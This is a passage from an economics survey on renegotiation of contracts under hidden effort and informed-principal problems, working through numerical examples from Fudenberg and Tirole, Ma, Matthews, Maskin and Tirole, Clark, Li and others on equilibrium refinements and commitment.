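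Gerratana and Koçkesen (2015), in *Commitment without reputation*, extended the analysis to games in which players have private information from the start, as the firm does in Dewatripont's account of entry. The second mover can commit only to plans that are renegotiation-proof and that the contract gives its player a reason to follow. If player 1 can read the contract, the second mover gets the highest payoff available from any such plan, given that player 1 responds optimally. If player 1 cannot read it, any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that rests on such a plan is possible, and the outcome depends on which plan player 1 expects.

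## Renegotiation after hidden effort, when the principal makes the offer (from 1990)

In the games with a delegate, the person who proposed new terms knew something the principal did not, so she had to decide what his proposal meant. Fudenberg and Tirole studied the case in which the uninformed principal proposes the new terms. She has no offer to interpret, so subgame perfection is enough, but she still cannot keep to the contract she would like to sign. The order of moves is the same as in the wage example: (1) the parties sign a contract, (2) the agent chooses his effort unseen, (3) the principal may offer a new contract, (4) the agent accepts or refuses it, and (5) the work succeeds or fails.

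A contract may be a menu, meaning a list of pay schemes from which the agent picks one after he has chosen his effort.

In this example, hard work again succeeds three times in four and light work once in four. This time a wage of *w* gives the agent satisfaction ln *w*, so the principal must pay *e*^*u* to give him satisfaction *u*. Hard work lowers his satisfaction by 0.5, and light work does not lower it. His outside option gives him satisfaction 0, the same as a sure wage of 1.

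Suppose first that nobody can change the contract. Let *g* be the satisfaction he gets from his wage after a success and *b* the satisfaction after a failure. The cheapest contract that secures hard work leaves him just willing to sign and just willing to work hard:

¾*g* + ¼*b* − 0.5 = 0 and ¼*g* + ¾*b* = 0.

The second equation gives *g* = −3*b*, and substituting this into the first gives *b* = −0.25 and *g* = 0.75. The wages are therefore about 2.117 after a success and 0.779 after a failure. On average the principal pays ¾ × 2.117 + ¼ × 0.779 ≈ 1.782 if the agent works hard and ¼ × 2.117 + ¾ × 0.779 ≈ 1.113 if he does not. This contract is the second best, meaning the best the principal can do when effort is hidden and the contract can never change.

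### Why the agent cannot work hard for certain

Suppose the agent signs this contract and plans to work hard for certain. At step 3 the principal would then gain by replacing the gamble with a sure wage, as she would with the contract that pays 6.25 or 0.25. A sure wage of *e*^0.5 ≈ 1.649 satisfies a hard worker equally well and saves the principal about 0.134, so she offers it and he accepts.

But an agent who took it easy would get the same offer. He would end up with 0.5, while the hard worker ends up with 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the plan to work hard is not a best reply. The same reasoning applies to any contract. If the principal is certain that the agent worked hard, she replaces any risky pay with a sure wage, and under a sure wage extra effort only makes him worse off.

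The principal can get some hard work only if the agent randomises, so that she remains unsure what he did. At step 3 she is then like a monopoly insurer that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones. Generous cover would suit the careful customers, but the careless ones would take it too. Fudenberg and Tirole made this comparison, drawing on Joseph Stiglitz's 1977 insurance model.

### How much hard work survives

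Let *x* be the probability that the agent works hard. Suppose the contract is a menu of two schemes, a sure wage of 1 for light workers and a risky wage of either 2.117 or 0.779 for hard workers. A light worker gets an expected utility of 0 from either scheme, so he is willing to choose the sure wage.

Suppose the principal makes the risky scheme a little safer by lowering the satisfaction after a success by 0.1 and raising it after a failure by 0.3. A hard worker is as well off as before, since ¾ × 0.1 = ¼ × 0.3. But a light worker, who fails more often, would now get 0.2 from the risky scheme. To keep him from choosing it, she must raise the sure wage from 1 to *e*^0.2 ≈ 1.221. The change saves her 0.083 on a hard worker and costs her 0.221 on a light one. If *x* is 0.8, she gains 0.8 × 0.083 − 0.2 × 0.221 ≈ 0.022 by making the offer. If *x* is 0.6, the offer would lose her money, so she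 leaves the contract unchanged.

To find the exact limit, consider a very small change of this kind. Let *P* be the chance of success after hard work and *p* the chance after light work, and let *m*(*u*) be the extra wage needed to give a little more satisfaction to someone who already has *u*, per unit of satisfaction. If she raises the light worker's satisfaction *l* by a tiny amount ε, she can lower *g* by ε(1 − *P*)/(*P* − *p*) and raise *b* by ε*P*/(*P* − *p*) without changing the hard worker's satisfaction or tempting the light worker. Her expected saving on a hard worker is

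ε × *P*(1 − *P*)/(*P* − *p*) × [*m*(*g*) − *m*(*b*)],

and her extra cost on a light worker is ε*m*(*l*). She makes this saving with probability *x* and bears this cost with probability 1 − *x*, so the change does not pay if

*m*(*g*) − *m*(*b*) ≤ (*P* − *p*)(1 − *x*) / (*P*(1 − *P*)*x*) × *m*(*l*).

Larger changes are also unprofitable, because each further step saves less and costs more than the one before. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* (Wickelgren 2003) lists this inequality with three simpler conditions for a contract to survive renegotiation. The light worker must get a sure wage, the hard worker's scheme must pay at least as much after a success as after a failure, and the light worker must be indifferent between the two schemes.

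With logarithmic satisfaction, *m*(*u*) is the wage. The left side of the inequality is 2.117 − 0.779 = 1.338, and the right side is 0.5(1 − *x*)/(0.1875*x*) × 1, or 2.667(1 − *x*)/*x*. This gives *x*/(1 − *x*) ≤ 1.993, so *x* can be at most about 0.67. If the agent did not mind risk, the left side would be zero and the limit would disappear, because the principal would gain nothing from insuring him.

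In the example, suppose a success is worth 4 to the principal and a failure nothing. Hard work then earns her 3 − 1.782 = 1.218 on average, and light work at a wage of 1 earns her 1 − 1 = 0. She would earn 1.218 if she could promise never to change the contract, but since she can't, she earns about 0.81. A hard worker's pay is the same in both cases, so the whole loss comes from the third of the time when the agent does light work.

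### Why renegotiation-proof contracts are enough

The calculation covers only contracts that the principal will not want to replace. A short proof shows that she cannot do better with a contract that she does replace.

Suppose the principal offers contract A and, in equilibrium, later replaces it with B. If she offers B at the start instead and keeps it, working hard with the same probability as before is still a best reply for the agent, because B determines his pay in either case. She also has no reason to replace B. If she could gain by replacing it with a third contract, C, that the agent would accept whether he had worked hard or lightly, he would also have accepted C in place of A, since he likes C at least as much as B and B at least as much as A. C would have cost her less than B, so B would not have been her best replacement for A. Offering B at the start therefore leads to the same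 effort and pay as offering A.

Fudenberg and Tirole note that the proof relies heavily on the principal making the offer. She picks the terms that are best for her among those the agent would accept. An agent who made the offer would also have to consider what the principal would infer from it, and might not propose a change that would benefit both.

Renegotiation can still happen in practice, despite the proof. Fudenberg and Tirole show that the principal can reach the same outcome by signing only the risky scheme at the start. The agent works hard with probability 0.67, and the principal then offers a sure wage of 1 as an alternative. The light worker takes it, which lowers the principal's average payment to him from 1.113 to 1, and the hard worker keeps the risky scheme.

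Fudenberg and Tirole saw a resemblance to the pay of executives, who have often made their most important decisions long before the results come in. The theory predicts that such executives will get to choose between safe pay and pay that depends on performance. Many American contracts of the time let executives convert a bonus they had already earned into stock options. Fudenberg and Tirole call the match a casual impression, and they did not test the theory against data on individual contracts.

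### A belief that needs no refinement

Once the parties have signed, play always reaches the principal's decision at step 3, whatever the agent did at step 2. If he plans to work hard with probability 0.67, she must believe that he did so with probability 0.67. Bayes' rule therefore always determines her belief, even after a contract that nobody offers in equilibrium. In *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026) keep this order of moves and use private messages to restore the second best. They point out that, for the same reason, their game needs no refinement of perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

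This model doesn't need a stricter concept than subgame perfection either, because subgame perfection already requires the principal's offer to be a best reply to the agent's actual mixture of effort. In the delegation games, a stricter concept showed that a commitment rested on an implausible refusal. Here the principal loses her commitment because she acts sensibly after the work is done, so a stricter concept cannot restore it.

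Yet the contract does not always determine the agent's plan. Under the menu above, he gets 0 from either hard or light work, so he is willing to choose either. If *x* is from 0 to 0.67, the principal keeps the menu and neither of them wants to change plans. If *x* were above 0.67, she would offer more insurance, light work would give the agent more than 0, and he would stop working hard. The menu therefore has infinitely many continuation equilibria, one for each *x* from 0 to 0.67, and her profit depends on which one follows.

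Fudenberg and Tirole assume that an indifferent agent randomises in the way the principal likes best. They defend this with the game theorist John Harsanyi's 1973 argument about randomised plans in general. Suppose the cost of hard work varies slightly across agents, say evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, and only the agent knows his own. The principal can set the pay so that an agent whose cost is about 0.503 is indifferent. The two-thirds of agents with lower costs then strictly prefer hard work, and the rest strictly prefer light work. Nobody randomises, but the principal still faces a hard worker about two times in three. Her calculation at step 3 is also unchanged, because the agent has already made the effort and his exact cost no longer matters.

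The principal can also remove the ambiguity by starting with a riskier contract. Suppose she signs a single scheme worth 0.8 to the agent after a success and −0.4 after a failure, or wages of about 2.226 and 0.670. If the agent keeps this scheme, he still gets 0 from working hard but now gets −0.1 from working lightly. If the principal believed that *x* was below 0.67, she would offer light workers a sure wage of less than 1, and the agent would then prefer to work hard for certain. If she believed that *x* was above 0.67, she would offer more than 1, and he would prefer to work lightly for certain. Only at 0.67 does she offer exactly 1 and leave him indifferent, so this contract has a single continuation equilibrium. Attar and colleagues likewise describe Fudenberg and Tirole's outcome as the only one that perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows.

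### Paying the agent more than he needs

The principal sometimes gives the agent a rent if the parties can renegotiate, but never if they cannot. A rent is any utility the agent gets beyond his outside option.

The earlier example, in which a wage of *w* gives satisfaction √*w* and the contract pays 6.25 or 0.25, shows why. Satisfaction *u* costs *u*², so *m*(*u*) is 2*u*. The risky scheme gives the agent satisfaction of 2.5 or 0.5, and a light worker needs 1 to make up for the effort of light work. The left side of the inequality is 5 − 1 = 4 and *m*(*l*) is 2, so *x* can be at most 4/7, or about 0.57. If the principal adds 0.1 to the agent's satisfaction in every case, the left side is still 4, but *m*(*l*) rises to 2.2 and *x* can reach 0.59. To insure hard workers further, the principal must also raise light workers' satisfaction, which now costs her more, so she is less tempted to offer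 the extra insurance.

The rent is costly because she pays it whether or not the agent works hard. In this example, paying it is worthwhile only if hard work raises her expected revenue by more than about 16.6, although it adds just 3.75 to her wage bill. With logarithmic satisfaction, a rent would raise all the wages in the same proportion and leave the limit on *x* unchanged, so she would never pay one. Fudenberg and Tirole found that rents can be worth paying when the agent's relative risk aversion, a measure of how much he dislikes gambles over a given share of his income, is constant and below one. It is one-half with √*w* and one with ln *w*.

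### More levels of effort, more rounds of offers

Fudenberg and Tirole show that an agent who can choose any level of effort above some minimum must randomize over a continuous range that starts at the minimum. If he never chose the levels just below some point in the range, the principal would offer slightly more insurance to agents at that point, since she could do so without attracting anyone else. The range also extends above the effort she would want if she could commit not to renegotiate. She would like as much of the probability as possible near that effort, but she needs enough weight on lower levels to deter herself from offering more insurance, and the cheapest way to arrange this includes some higher levels.

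Allowing more rounds of offers does not help the principal. Wickelgren considers a fixed, known number of rounds in which the agent makes some offers and the principal makes others. *Renegotiation and Optimality in Agency Contracts* (Ma, 1994) found, under a restriction on the principal's beliefs, that the second best can survive if the agent makes all the offers. But a single offer by the principal, in any round, brings back Fudenberg and Tirole's outcome. If she were sure the agent had worked hard, she would offer full insurance when her turn came, and the agent would never give it up afterwards.

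The principal can do worse if nobody knows which round will be the last. The agent must then pick a scheme from the menu in case the result arrives at once. If only hard workers pick the risky scheme, his choice reveals his effort, and in the next round she will offer him a sure wage of 1.649. A light worker who foresees this has a reason to pick the risky scheme too. Wickelgren shows that this can lower the maximum *x* and raise the principal's cost of any given *x*. A light worker must then bear some risk part of the time, and a hard worker must bear even more.

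### What the old contract still protects

The principal in these models retains some commitment, because the agent can refuse her offer and keep the contract he signed. Netzer and Scheuer (2010), in *Competitive Markets without Commitment*, remove this protection. In their model, agents differ in how much they dislike effort, and this difference replaces the randomising. After agents have chosen their effort, a benevolent government sets everyone's pay and is not bound by its earlier announcements. For a broad class of such governments, the only equilibrium has full insurance for everyone and no effort, because these governments favour people who expect poor results and cannot commit in advance not to help them.

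Competing firms do better in the same situation, even though they can change their contracts too. Each firm wants customers who worked hard, and it attracts them with a contract that is unattractive to those who took it easy because it leaves some risk. Hard workers end up with better terms, which gives people a reason to work hard. Netzer and Scheuer show that everybody can be better off under this market than under the government if the market is competitive enough and separates the two groups sufficiently.

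### When the first choice gives the secret away

In all these cases the principal never sees the agent's effort. Renegotiation can also undo a contract when the informed party's behaviour reveals its private information. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* describes a risk-averse firm that buys insurance against bad times. Only the firm learns whether business is good or bad, but everyone can see how many workers it employs in each of two periods.

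If the contract could never change, the insurer would pay the firm more in bad times on condition that in both periods it employed fewer workers than would be efficient. Low employment deters a prosperous firm from claiming to be in trouble, because such a firm would lose more by turning workers away. But once the firm has cut employment in the first period, the insurer knows that business is bad, so low employment in the second period no longer serves a purpose. The insurer proposes to raise employment to the efficient level, and the two share the gain. A prosperous firm that foresees this has more reason to feign trouble at the start.

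A contract can avoid this by having the firm employ the same number of workers in the first period whether business is good or bad, so that the insurer learns nothing, or by giving up low employment in the second period from the beginning. As a compromise, a prosperous firm can sometimes imitate a struggling one, much as the agent randomises over effort. Suppose that good and bad times are equally likely, that a worker costs 10 in the second period, and that one more would produce 12 in bad times and 15 in good times. If the insurer adds a worker to the contract for bad times and takes the gain of 2 for itself, a struggling firm is no worse off. An imitator would gain 15 − 10 − 2 = 3, so the insurer would have to concede 3 to any prosperous firm that had been imitating. The insurer leaves the contract alone if 3 times the probability that a prosperous firm imitates is at least 2, so the prosperous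 firm must imitate at least two-thirds of the time.

When contracts can be renegotiated, the parties may prefer to have less information. *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) studies an owner and a manager who first invests in equipment and then hires staff. Only the manager knows how much of the task he can delegate. If the owner sees the investment, it may reveal what the manager knows, and the two will then rewrite the hiring terms meant to limit the manager's claims. When staff are cheap enough relative to equipment and the uncertainty is large, the two can do better if the owner never checks the investment, even if checking is free. The owner can credibly commit to not checking if monitoring has to be set up in advance. Without renegotiation, extra information could never make the parties worse off, because they could always write a contract that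 ignored it.

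## Offers by the better-informed side, and limits on what they can be taken to mean (from 1992)

When the principal proposes new terms after the agent has done his work, her offer reveals nothing to him, because she knows nothing that he doesn't. Suppose instead that the agent makes the only new offer and the principal accepts or refuses it. He knows how hard he worked, so his offer may reveal his effort, and she has to decide what to infer from it before she answers. If his strategy never included that offer, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what she should infer.

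The figures with logarithmic satisfaction, which come from the model of Fudenberg and Tirole, show what she risks. The parties have signed the gamble that pays 2.117 after a success and 0.779 after a failure. The agent now claims to have worked hard and asks for a sure wage of 1.649 in its place, which a hard worker values exactly as much as the gamble. If the claim is true, the principal saves 0.134 on average. If it is false, the gamble would have cost her only 1.113, so she loses 0.535. Let *x* be the probability that she gives to hard work. She should accept if

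0.134*x* ≥ 0.535(1 − *x*),

that is, if *x* is at least 0.80.

### What the principal may believe

Under perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE), she can hold any belief after an offer that the agent never planned to make. If her *x* is below 0.80, she refuses. If it is above 0.80, she accepts, but then the agent would do better to take it easy and ask for the same wage, which would give him 0.5 instead of 0. The offer would then be part of his plan, so *x* would be zero by Bayes' rule and she would refuse. She therefore does not grant this request in any equilibrium.

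Refusing it does not make the agent work hard, however. As in the first wage example, he can take it easy and then ask for a sure wage that she should accept whatever she believes. Here, any wage below 1.113 would do, leaving him with up to ln 1.113 ≈ 0.107 instead of 0. The gamble therefore produces no hard work if the parties sign it on its own and the agent can propose new terms.

The principal can fix this by signing the menu that lets the agent choose between the gamble and a sure wage of 1. A light worker takes the sure wage, so he costs her 1 and she has no reason to agree to more. For any new contract that would benefit the agent, she can now hold a belief that justifies refusing it. If the contract would benefit a light worker, it would cost her more than 1 on him, so she can refuse because she believes he did light work. If it would benefit only a hard worker, it would cost her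 more than 1.782 on him, because the gamble is the cheapest way to reward hard work without tempting a light worker. She can then refuse because she believes he worked hard.

With these refusals in place, the agent can work hard for certain, and the principal gets the second best. But the menu gives him 0 from either level of effort, so he can also take it easy for certain, or randomise in any proportion. Suppose a success is worth 4 to her and a failure 2. Her average profit is then 3.5 − 1.782 = 1.718 if he works hard and 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 if he doesn't, and every profit in between arises in some continuation equilibrium. The intuitive criterion does not narrow this range. If an agent asks for a sure wage of 1.7, for example, she cannot use it to rule out that he took it easy, because a light worker would be as glad of that wage as a hard worker.

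### Two conditions that restore the second best

Ma restricted the principal's beliefs. If exactly one action is optimal for the agent under both the signed contract and the one he proposes, the principal must believe that he took that action. Every PBE that meets this condition leads to the second best.

Suppose first that an agent who holds the menu asks for a sure wage. Either level of effort is optimal under the menu, but only light work is optimal under a sure wage. Since light work is the only action optimal under both, the condition requires the principal to conclude that he chose it, where otherwise she might only suspect it.

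It can also require her to trust him, but this takes a different kind of initial contract. Suppose the principal sells the agent the project for 1.70. He keeps whatever it brings in, so he is left with 2.30 after a success and 0.30 after a failure. If he kept all of this risk, he would get −0.18 from hard work and −0.69 from light work, both worse than turning the contract down. He therefore buys only if he expects to pass some of the risk back to her.

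After working, he can propose that the principal take the project back and pay him 2.128 after a success and 0.775 after a failure, which is slightly steeper than the second-best contract. Under these terms, hard work gives him 0.0025 and light work −0.0025. Hard work is therefore the only optimal action under both the sale and the new terms, so Ma's condition requires her to believe that he worked hard. She accepts because the new terms would then earn her about 1.711, more than the 1.70 she already has. Since he can count on this, he buys the project. The same argument works for any price below 1.718, so no equilibrium can leave her with less than that. She cannot get more either, because any outcome they reach by renegotiating could also have come from a contract they promised never to change.

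Forward induction also leads to this belief. The agent could have had 0 by declining to buy the project. An agent who bought it, shirked and then proposed these terms would end up with less than 0, so only an agent who worked hard would rationally both buy the project and propose them. Matthews (1995), in *Renegotiation of Sales Contracts*, used a fairly weak condition of this type in a model where a contract contains a single pay scheme instead of a menu and the agent has all the bargaining power in renegotiation. Every equilibrium that meets the condition gives the second best and involves renegotiation. If the agent can choose from a rich set of effort levels, the principal always starts by selling him the project.

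The sale protects her because it fixes what she gets if they fail to agree. Under the plain gamble, he could put in little effort, which made the gamble worth only 2.5 − 1.113 = 1.387 to her, and then propose terms that left her no better off. After the sale she has 1.70 whatever he does. In the 1993 working paper of the same title, Matthews lists three weaknesses that lead her to insist on a sale: the agent has the bargaining power, she cannot observe his effort, and he has the range of efforts needed to exploit the details of a contract. The working paper also allows for menus. If choosing from a menu costs the agent anything at all, the final contract still consists of a single scheme and renegotiation still takes place. If writing a menu is also costly, the first contract is again a sale, provided that he has that range of efforts.

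Without a condition on beliefs, the sale at 1.70 can fail. The principal may take every proposal as a sign of light work and refuse it, and an agent who expects this won't buy. He would still buy at about 1.52, since hard work is then worth the risk even if he bears all of it. So she can count on about 1.52 in any PBE, and the remaining 0.2 depends on how she would interpret a proposal. With the terms above, she gains 0.011 if he worked hard and loses 0.313 if he didn't, so she should accept only if she is about 97 percent sure that he worked hard. A small suspicion that agents sometimes choose light work by mistake would be enough to make her refuse.

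### If the principal can speak even once

Wickelgren found that these results hold in a longer negotiation only if the agent makes every offer. A single offer by the principal, in any round, brings back Fudenberg and Tirole's outcome. When only the agent makes offers, a hard worker shows that he worked hard by not asking for more insurance, since the principal would take the request as a sign of light work. But if the principal can also make an offer, she will offer full insurance to an agent who has convinced her in this way. A light worker can then get full insurance by waiting for her offer, so not asking no longer shows that an agent worked hard.

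Wickelgren adds that if the party making the offer in each round is chosen at random, the outcome approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's as the probability that the principal gets to make at least one offer approaches one. The second best therefore depends on a procedure in which the principal can only accept or reject offers, which is a strong assumption when the two parties can talk freely.

The second best can be unattainable even if the principal never makes an offer. Maskin and Tirole (1992), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II*, studied which outcomes are immune to renegotiation when the better-informed party proposes. Their strong renegotiation-proofness requires that the contract survive in every equilibrium of the renegotiation, while a weaker test would require this in at least one. (Gerratana and Koçkesen used "strong renegotiation-proofness" for a different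 test, which adds the intuitive criterion.) Fudenberg and Tirole, citing an early version of the work, note that their own conclusions still hold if the agent proposes and the contract must be strongly renegotiation-proof.

If everyone takes it for granted that the agent worked hard, the bargaining over the menu that follows has at least two equilibria. In one, the principal assumes that any request to replace the menu comes from an agent who worked lightly, and she refuses. In the other, the agent asks for a sure wage of 1.75, as expected, and she agrees because it saves her money. Because the second equilibrium exists, the menu fails the strong test, and an agent who expected that equilibrium would not have worked hard. If she puts the probability that he worked hard at about 67 percent or less, the menu is not replaced in any equilibrium. With a success worth 4 and a failure 2, her profit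 is then about 1.64, compared with 1.718 under Ma's or Matthews's condition. The players, payoffs and order of moves are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which continuation equilibrium the economist expects once the work is done.

### A proposer who was informed from the start

In these models the agent creates his private information by choosing his effort. Maskin and Tirole mainly study a party who has private information before anyone offers a contract, and whose information matters directly to the other side. They call the proposer the principal, regardless of who pays. The principal offers a contract, the other party accepts or rejects it, and they carry it out if it is accepted. The contract may be a menu from which the principal chooses later, so principals with different information can all propose the same contract without revealing what they know.

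The labour market with two types of worker is an example if workers make the offers. Nine in ten workers have productivity 2 and the rest have productivity 1. A worker's cost of education is the amount of education divided by his productivity. A worker proposes a contract that sets his education and wage, and an employer accepts or refuses it.

An employer will accept some contracts whatever it believes about the worker's type, because it cannot lose on either type. The best of these for both types lets a worker choose between a wage of 1 without education and a wage of 2 with one unit of education. The two types then get payoffs of 1 and 1.5, as under the intuitive criterion when workers chose their education first. Maskin and Tirole call this outcome the Rothschild–Stiglitz–Wilson (RSW) allocation, after work on insurance markets. Neither type has to settle for less, since any worker can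 propose this contract and be sure that the employer will accept it.

Almost any outcome above the floor is possible. Nishimura (2019), in *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading*, defines equilibrium for this kind of game. Let *U*(θ) be type θ's payoff in the proposed equilibrium. The proposal is an equilibrium if, for every other contract *G*, there is some belief, and some equilibrium of the play that follows *G* under that belief, in which every type θ gets at most *U*(θ). The economist can choose both the belief and the continuation separately for each *G*.

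Maskin and Tirole show that the equilibrium outcomes are then the feasible ones that give every type at least the floor. Their result requires that, under some belief that gives every type some weight, the floor cannot be improved for all types at once. This holds here if the employer thinks that at least half of the workers are less productive. Paying everyone 1.9 without education is one such outcome, and so is paying everyone 1.6, with employers keeping the difference. Dosis (2016), in *On the Informed Principal Model with Common Values*, gives conditions for describing the equilibria of this kind of game and reports results that differ significantly from Maskin and Tirole's.

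The intuitive criterion first excludes the types who could not gain from proposing *G*. The equilibrium then fails if one of the remaining types would gain under every continuation and every belief confined to those types, not just under some. According to Nishimura, Maskin and Tirole proved that only the proposer's worst equilibrium survives if the proposer alone has private information. Nishimura extended the result to a seller and a buyer who each have private information about a good's value, showing that only the seller's worst equilibrium survives. The extension took extra work because a seller there may benefit from concealing her information, which makes a revealing offer less attractive.

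### Renegotiation before anyone has studied

The surviving outcome has a weakness that does not appear in the one-shot game. Once a worker commits to one unit of education, he has shown that he is productive, and actually getting the education would be a waste. Before he starts studying, he and the employer could replace the contract with one that pays 1.9 and requires no education. The worker would then get 1.9 instead of 1.5, and the employer would make 0.1. But a less productive worker who foresaw this would sign the first contract too.

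Poitevin and Beaudry (1993), in *Signalling and Renegotiation in Contractual Relationships*, let the parties renegotiate as many times as they like before they carry out the contract. The separating outcome that one-shot models usually select is then never an equilibrium outcome. In some equilibria, all types sign the same contract at first and separate only in later rounds. What they end up with then depends on the uninformed side's initial beliefs about how common each type is, whereas the floor does not.

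Even when the parties can renegotiate without limit and cannot promise to stop, the contracts they finally carry out may still contain wasteful distortions. Poitevin and Beaudry found that the outcomes can resemble those of markets where the uninformed side makes the offers and a customer may buy several contracts at once.

Beaudry and Poitevin (1995), in *Contract Renegotiation*, compared renegotiation at different stages of a contract. At the interim stage, while one side's information is still private, renegotiation does not shrink the set of attainable contracts, whichever side makes the offers. Once behaviour under the contract has revealed the information, renegotiation shrinks the set by an amount that depends on who makes the offers. This fits the contrast between Fudenberg and Tirole's model and Ma's, although in those models the agent's private information is about his own effort.

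### A firm that knows more than its worker

If the other side also has to work under the contract, its beliefs matter both when it decides whether to sign and when it decides how hard to work. Clark (2021) studied this case in *The Informed Principal with Agent Moral Hazard*. A firm wants to hire an employee for a task whose quality θ is 2 or 4 with equal chance, and only the firm knows which. Effort *e* brings in θ*e* on average and costs the employee *e*²/2. The contract gives him a share *s* of the profit and may charge him a fee. If he believes the quality is θ, he chooses *e* = θ*s*.

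If everyone knew θ, the firm would let the employee keep all the profit and charge him the whole surplus, θ²/2, which is 2 for the poor task and 8 for the good one. When only the firm knows θ, a firm with the poor task would claim to have the good one in order to charge 8. But there is an equilibrium in which both kinds of firm charge 5 for the whole profit, so that the employee breaks even on average, and tell him the quality once he has signed. They have no reason to lie then, because their payoff no longer depends on his effort.

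Suppose a firm unexpectedly offers the employee half the profit for a fee of 1.5. The employee's most favourable belief is that θ is 4, in which case he would choose an effort of 2. A firm with the poor task would then collect 2 from its half of the profit and 1.5 from the fee, or 3.5 in all, which is less than the 5 it already gets. A firm with the good task would collect 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. Only the firm with the good task could gain from this offer, and an employee who understood this would sign, since he would end up with 0.5. The equilibrium at 5 holds only if he believes the offer comes from a firm with the poor task. Clark regards such beliefs as implausible and proposes a condition in the spirit of the intuitive criterion, payoff-plausibility, that excludes them. In this example it also removes every other equilibrium outcome that is efficient for the two kinds of firm.

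In this example, the counterpart of Maskin and Tirole's floor is 2 for the firm with the poor task, which sells the whole profit at that price, and 4 for the firm with the good task, which keeps half the profit and charges nothing. The firm with the poor task would also get 2 from the second contract, so it gains nothing by copying it. But the firm with the good task can no longer be sure of 4. If the employee believed the firm had the poor task, he would still sign, since he would gain 0.5, but he would choose an effort of 1 instead of 2, and the firm would get 2. Clark finds that equilibria below the floor exist when the other side chooses a hidden effort. In a broad class of settings, payoff-plausibility rules them out.

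Whether it goes on to select the floor itself depends on what contracts the firm can write. If each contract must fix a share and a fee, payoff-plausibility typically leads to complete separation. If the firm can reserve the right to choose later among terms that may include a lottery, different types can sometimes keep proposing the same contract, which can be more efficient. Clark argues that such flexible contracts are realistic, since publishers' contracts with authors, for example, often leave several options open.

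### When the hidden fact is whether the proposer will keep her word

In Li (2026), *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, the principal's private information is the strength of her own commitment. A borrower offers an investor an interest rate *r*, and the investor decides how much to invest. An investment of *i* is worth 2*i* to the borrower and costs the investor *i* + *i*²/2. When the loan falls due, the borrower can repay *i* + *ri* or default, in which case a court gives her endowment to the investor. A borrower with a small endowment has little to lose by defaulting, and only she knows what her endowment is worth.

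In the last of the game's four stages, the borrower repays or defaults, whichever is better for her, so the analyst can replace that stage with the larger of the two payoffs. Li also assumes that the investor never prefers to reject an offer, so the remaining game is an ordinary signalling game in which the rate is the message and the investment is the response. PBE does not restrict the investor's beliefs after a rate that no borrower offers, and the intuitive criterion applies directly.

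Suppose that one borrower in five is weak, with an endowment of 0.1, and the rest are strong, with an endowment of 1. If the investor could see endowments, the weak borrower would offer about 9.2 percent, the highest rate she could be trusted to pay, and would earn 0.083. The strong borrower would offer 50 percent and earn 0.25. With endowments hidden, this cannot be an equilibrium, because the weak borrower would also offer 50 percent, attract a large investment and default.

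In one equilibrium, the strong and weak borrowers both offer a rate of 50 percent, and the investor, who allows for default, invests 0.2. The strong borrower repays and earns 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. The weak one defaults and earns 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Neither changes her offer, because the investor would take any other rate as a sign that the borrower is weak.

The intuitive criterion removes this equilibrium. If a borrower offered 19 percent, an investor who was sure of repayment would invest 0.19. The weak borrower would default on that and earn 0.38 − 0.1 = 0.28, less than she has now, so she could not gain from the offer whatever the investor believed. The strong borrower would earn 0.19 × 0.81 ≈ 0.154, more than she has now. The investor must therefore attribute the offer to the strong borrower, who then has a reason to make it. A similar argument rules out every equilibrium in which some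 borrowers repay at a rate on which others default. A well-chosen lower rate slightly reduces the investment that borrowers receive, but those who repay save more than that in interest, while those who would default save nothing.

In the only remaining outcome, both borrowers offer 9.2 percent and earn 0.083. Both they and the investor are worse off, and the investor's average payoff falls from 0.04 to about 0.004. Li proves that, with any number of types, each earns what the type with the least commitment power would earn if everybody knew her type. Public information about borrowers therefore helps only if it rules out that type. For credit ratings, the model predicts that each borrower in a rating band gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower in it.

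In earlier models of principals with hidden commitment power, by contrast, private information does shape the contract. Li offers two possible explanations for the difference. The relationships in those models continue over time, and the analysis selects equilibria that are either best for the principal or Pareto efficient.

### Competing speeches

These refinements are also most open to objection in how they choose among equilibria. In the labour market, the equilibrium that pays everyone 1.9 fails once employers accept that only a productive worker would get a little education. The intuitive criterion selects the outcome in which the two types end up with 1 and 1.5. But a worker could then propose a wage of 1.85 without education and argue that every worker would like this contract, so the employer can infer nothing about his type from the proposal. An employer who agrees expects a productivity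 of 1.9 and should accept. Under the intuitive criterion, however, the employer can refuse, because it may believe that the proposal came from a less productive worker, who would also gain from it.

Each argument is reasonable, but each rules out the equilibrium that the other supports. Roger Myerson's 1983 theory of informed principals follows the second argument. On this view, a proposer who can communicate effectively should pick only contracts that no other feasible contract improves on for all her types, which here means paying everyone 1.9. Balkenborg and Makris (2009), in *Neutral Optima in Informed Principal Problems with Common Values*, constructed such an outcome step by step and showed that it is always one of Maskin and Tirole's equilibria. With two types, it is also a "neutral optimum", Myerson's proposal for what an informed proposer would choose. Nishimura uses the intuitive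 criterion but does not reject Myerson's approach. Both rest on an imaginary speech by the proposer, and Nishimura leaves open which speech is more convincing.

A second difficulty is that the intuitive criterion ignores how common each type is. If only one worker in a thousand were less productive, the others would still have to study and end up with 1.5, even though an employer that hired at random would break even at a wage of 1.999. In Li's example, a strong borrower would earn 0.083 if one borrower in a thousand were weak, but 0.25 if none were. It is hard to believe that an investor would treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of default so differently from none. Poitevin and Beaudry's equilibria, where outcomes can vary with the initial beliefs, suggest that some of this jump comes from allowing only one offer.

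All these conditions also assume that both sides interpret an unexpected offer in the same way. Ma's principal has to treat the signed contract and the new proposal as parts of a single plan, and the agent has to know that she will. If he expects her to think that he made a mistake, he won't buy the project. Neither can check the other's interpretation in advance, because no one makes the unexpected offer in equilibrium.

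## Secret offers to several buyers, and laboratory tests of beliefs (from 1994)

A retailer's goods are worth less when its competitors buy more from the same supplier, because the retail price falls. If contracts are secret, the retailer has to guess what its competitors agreed to.

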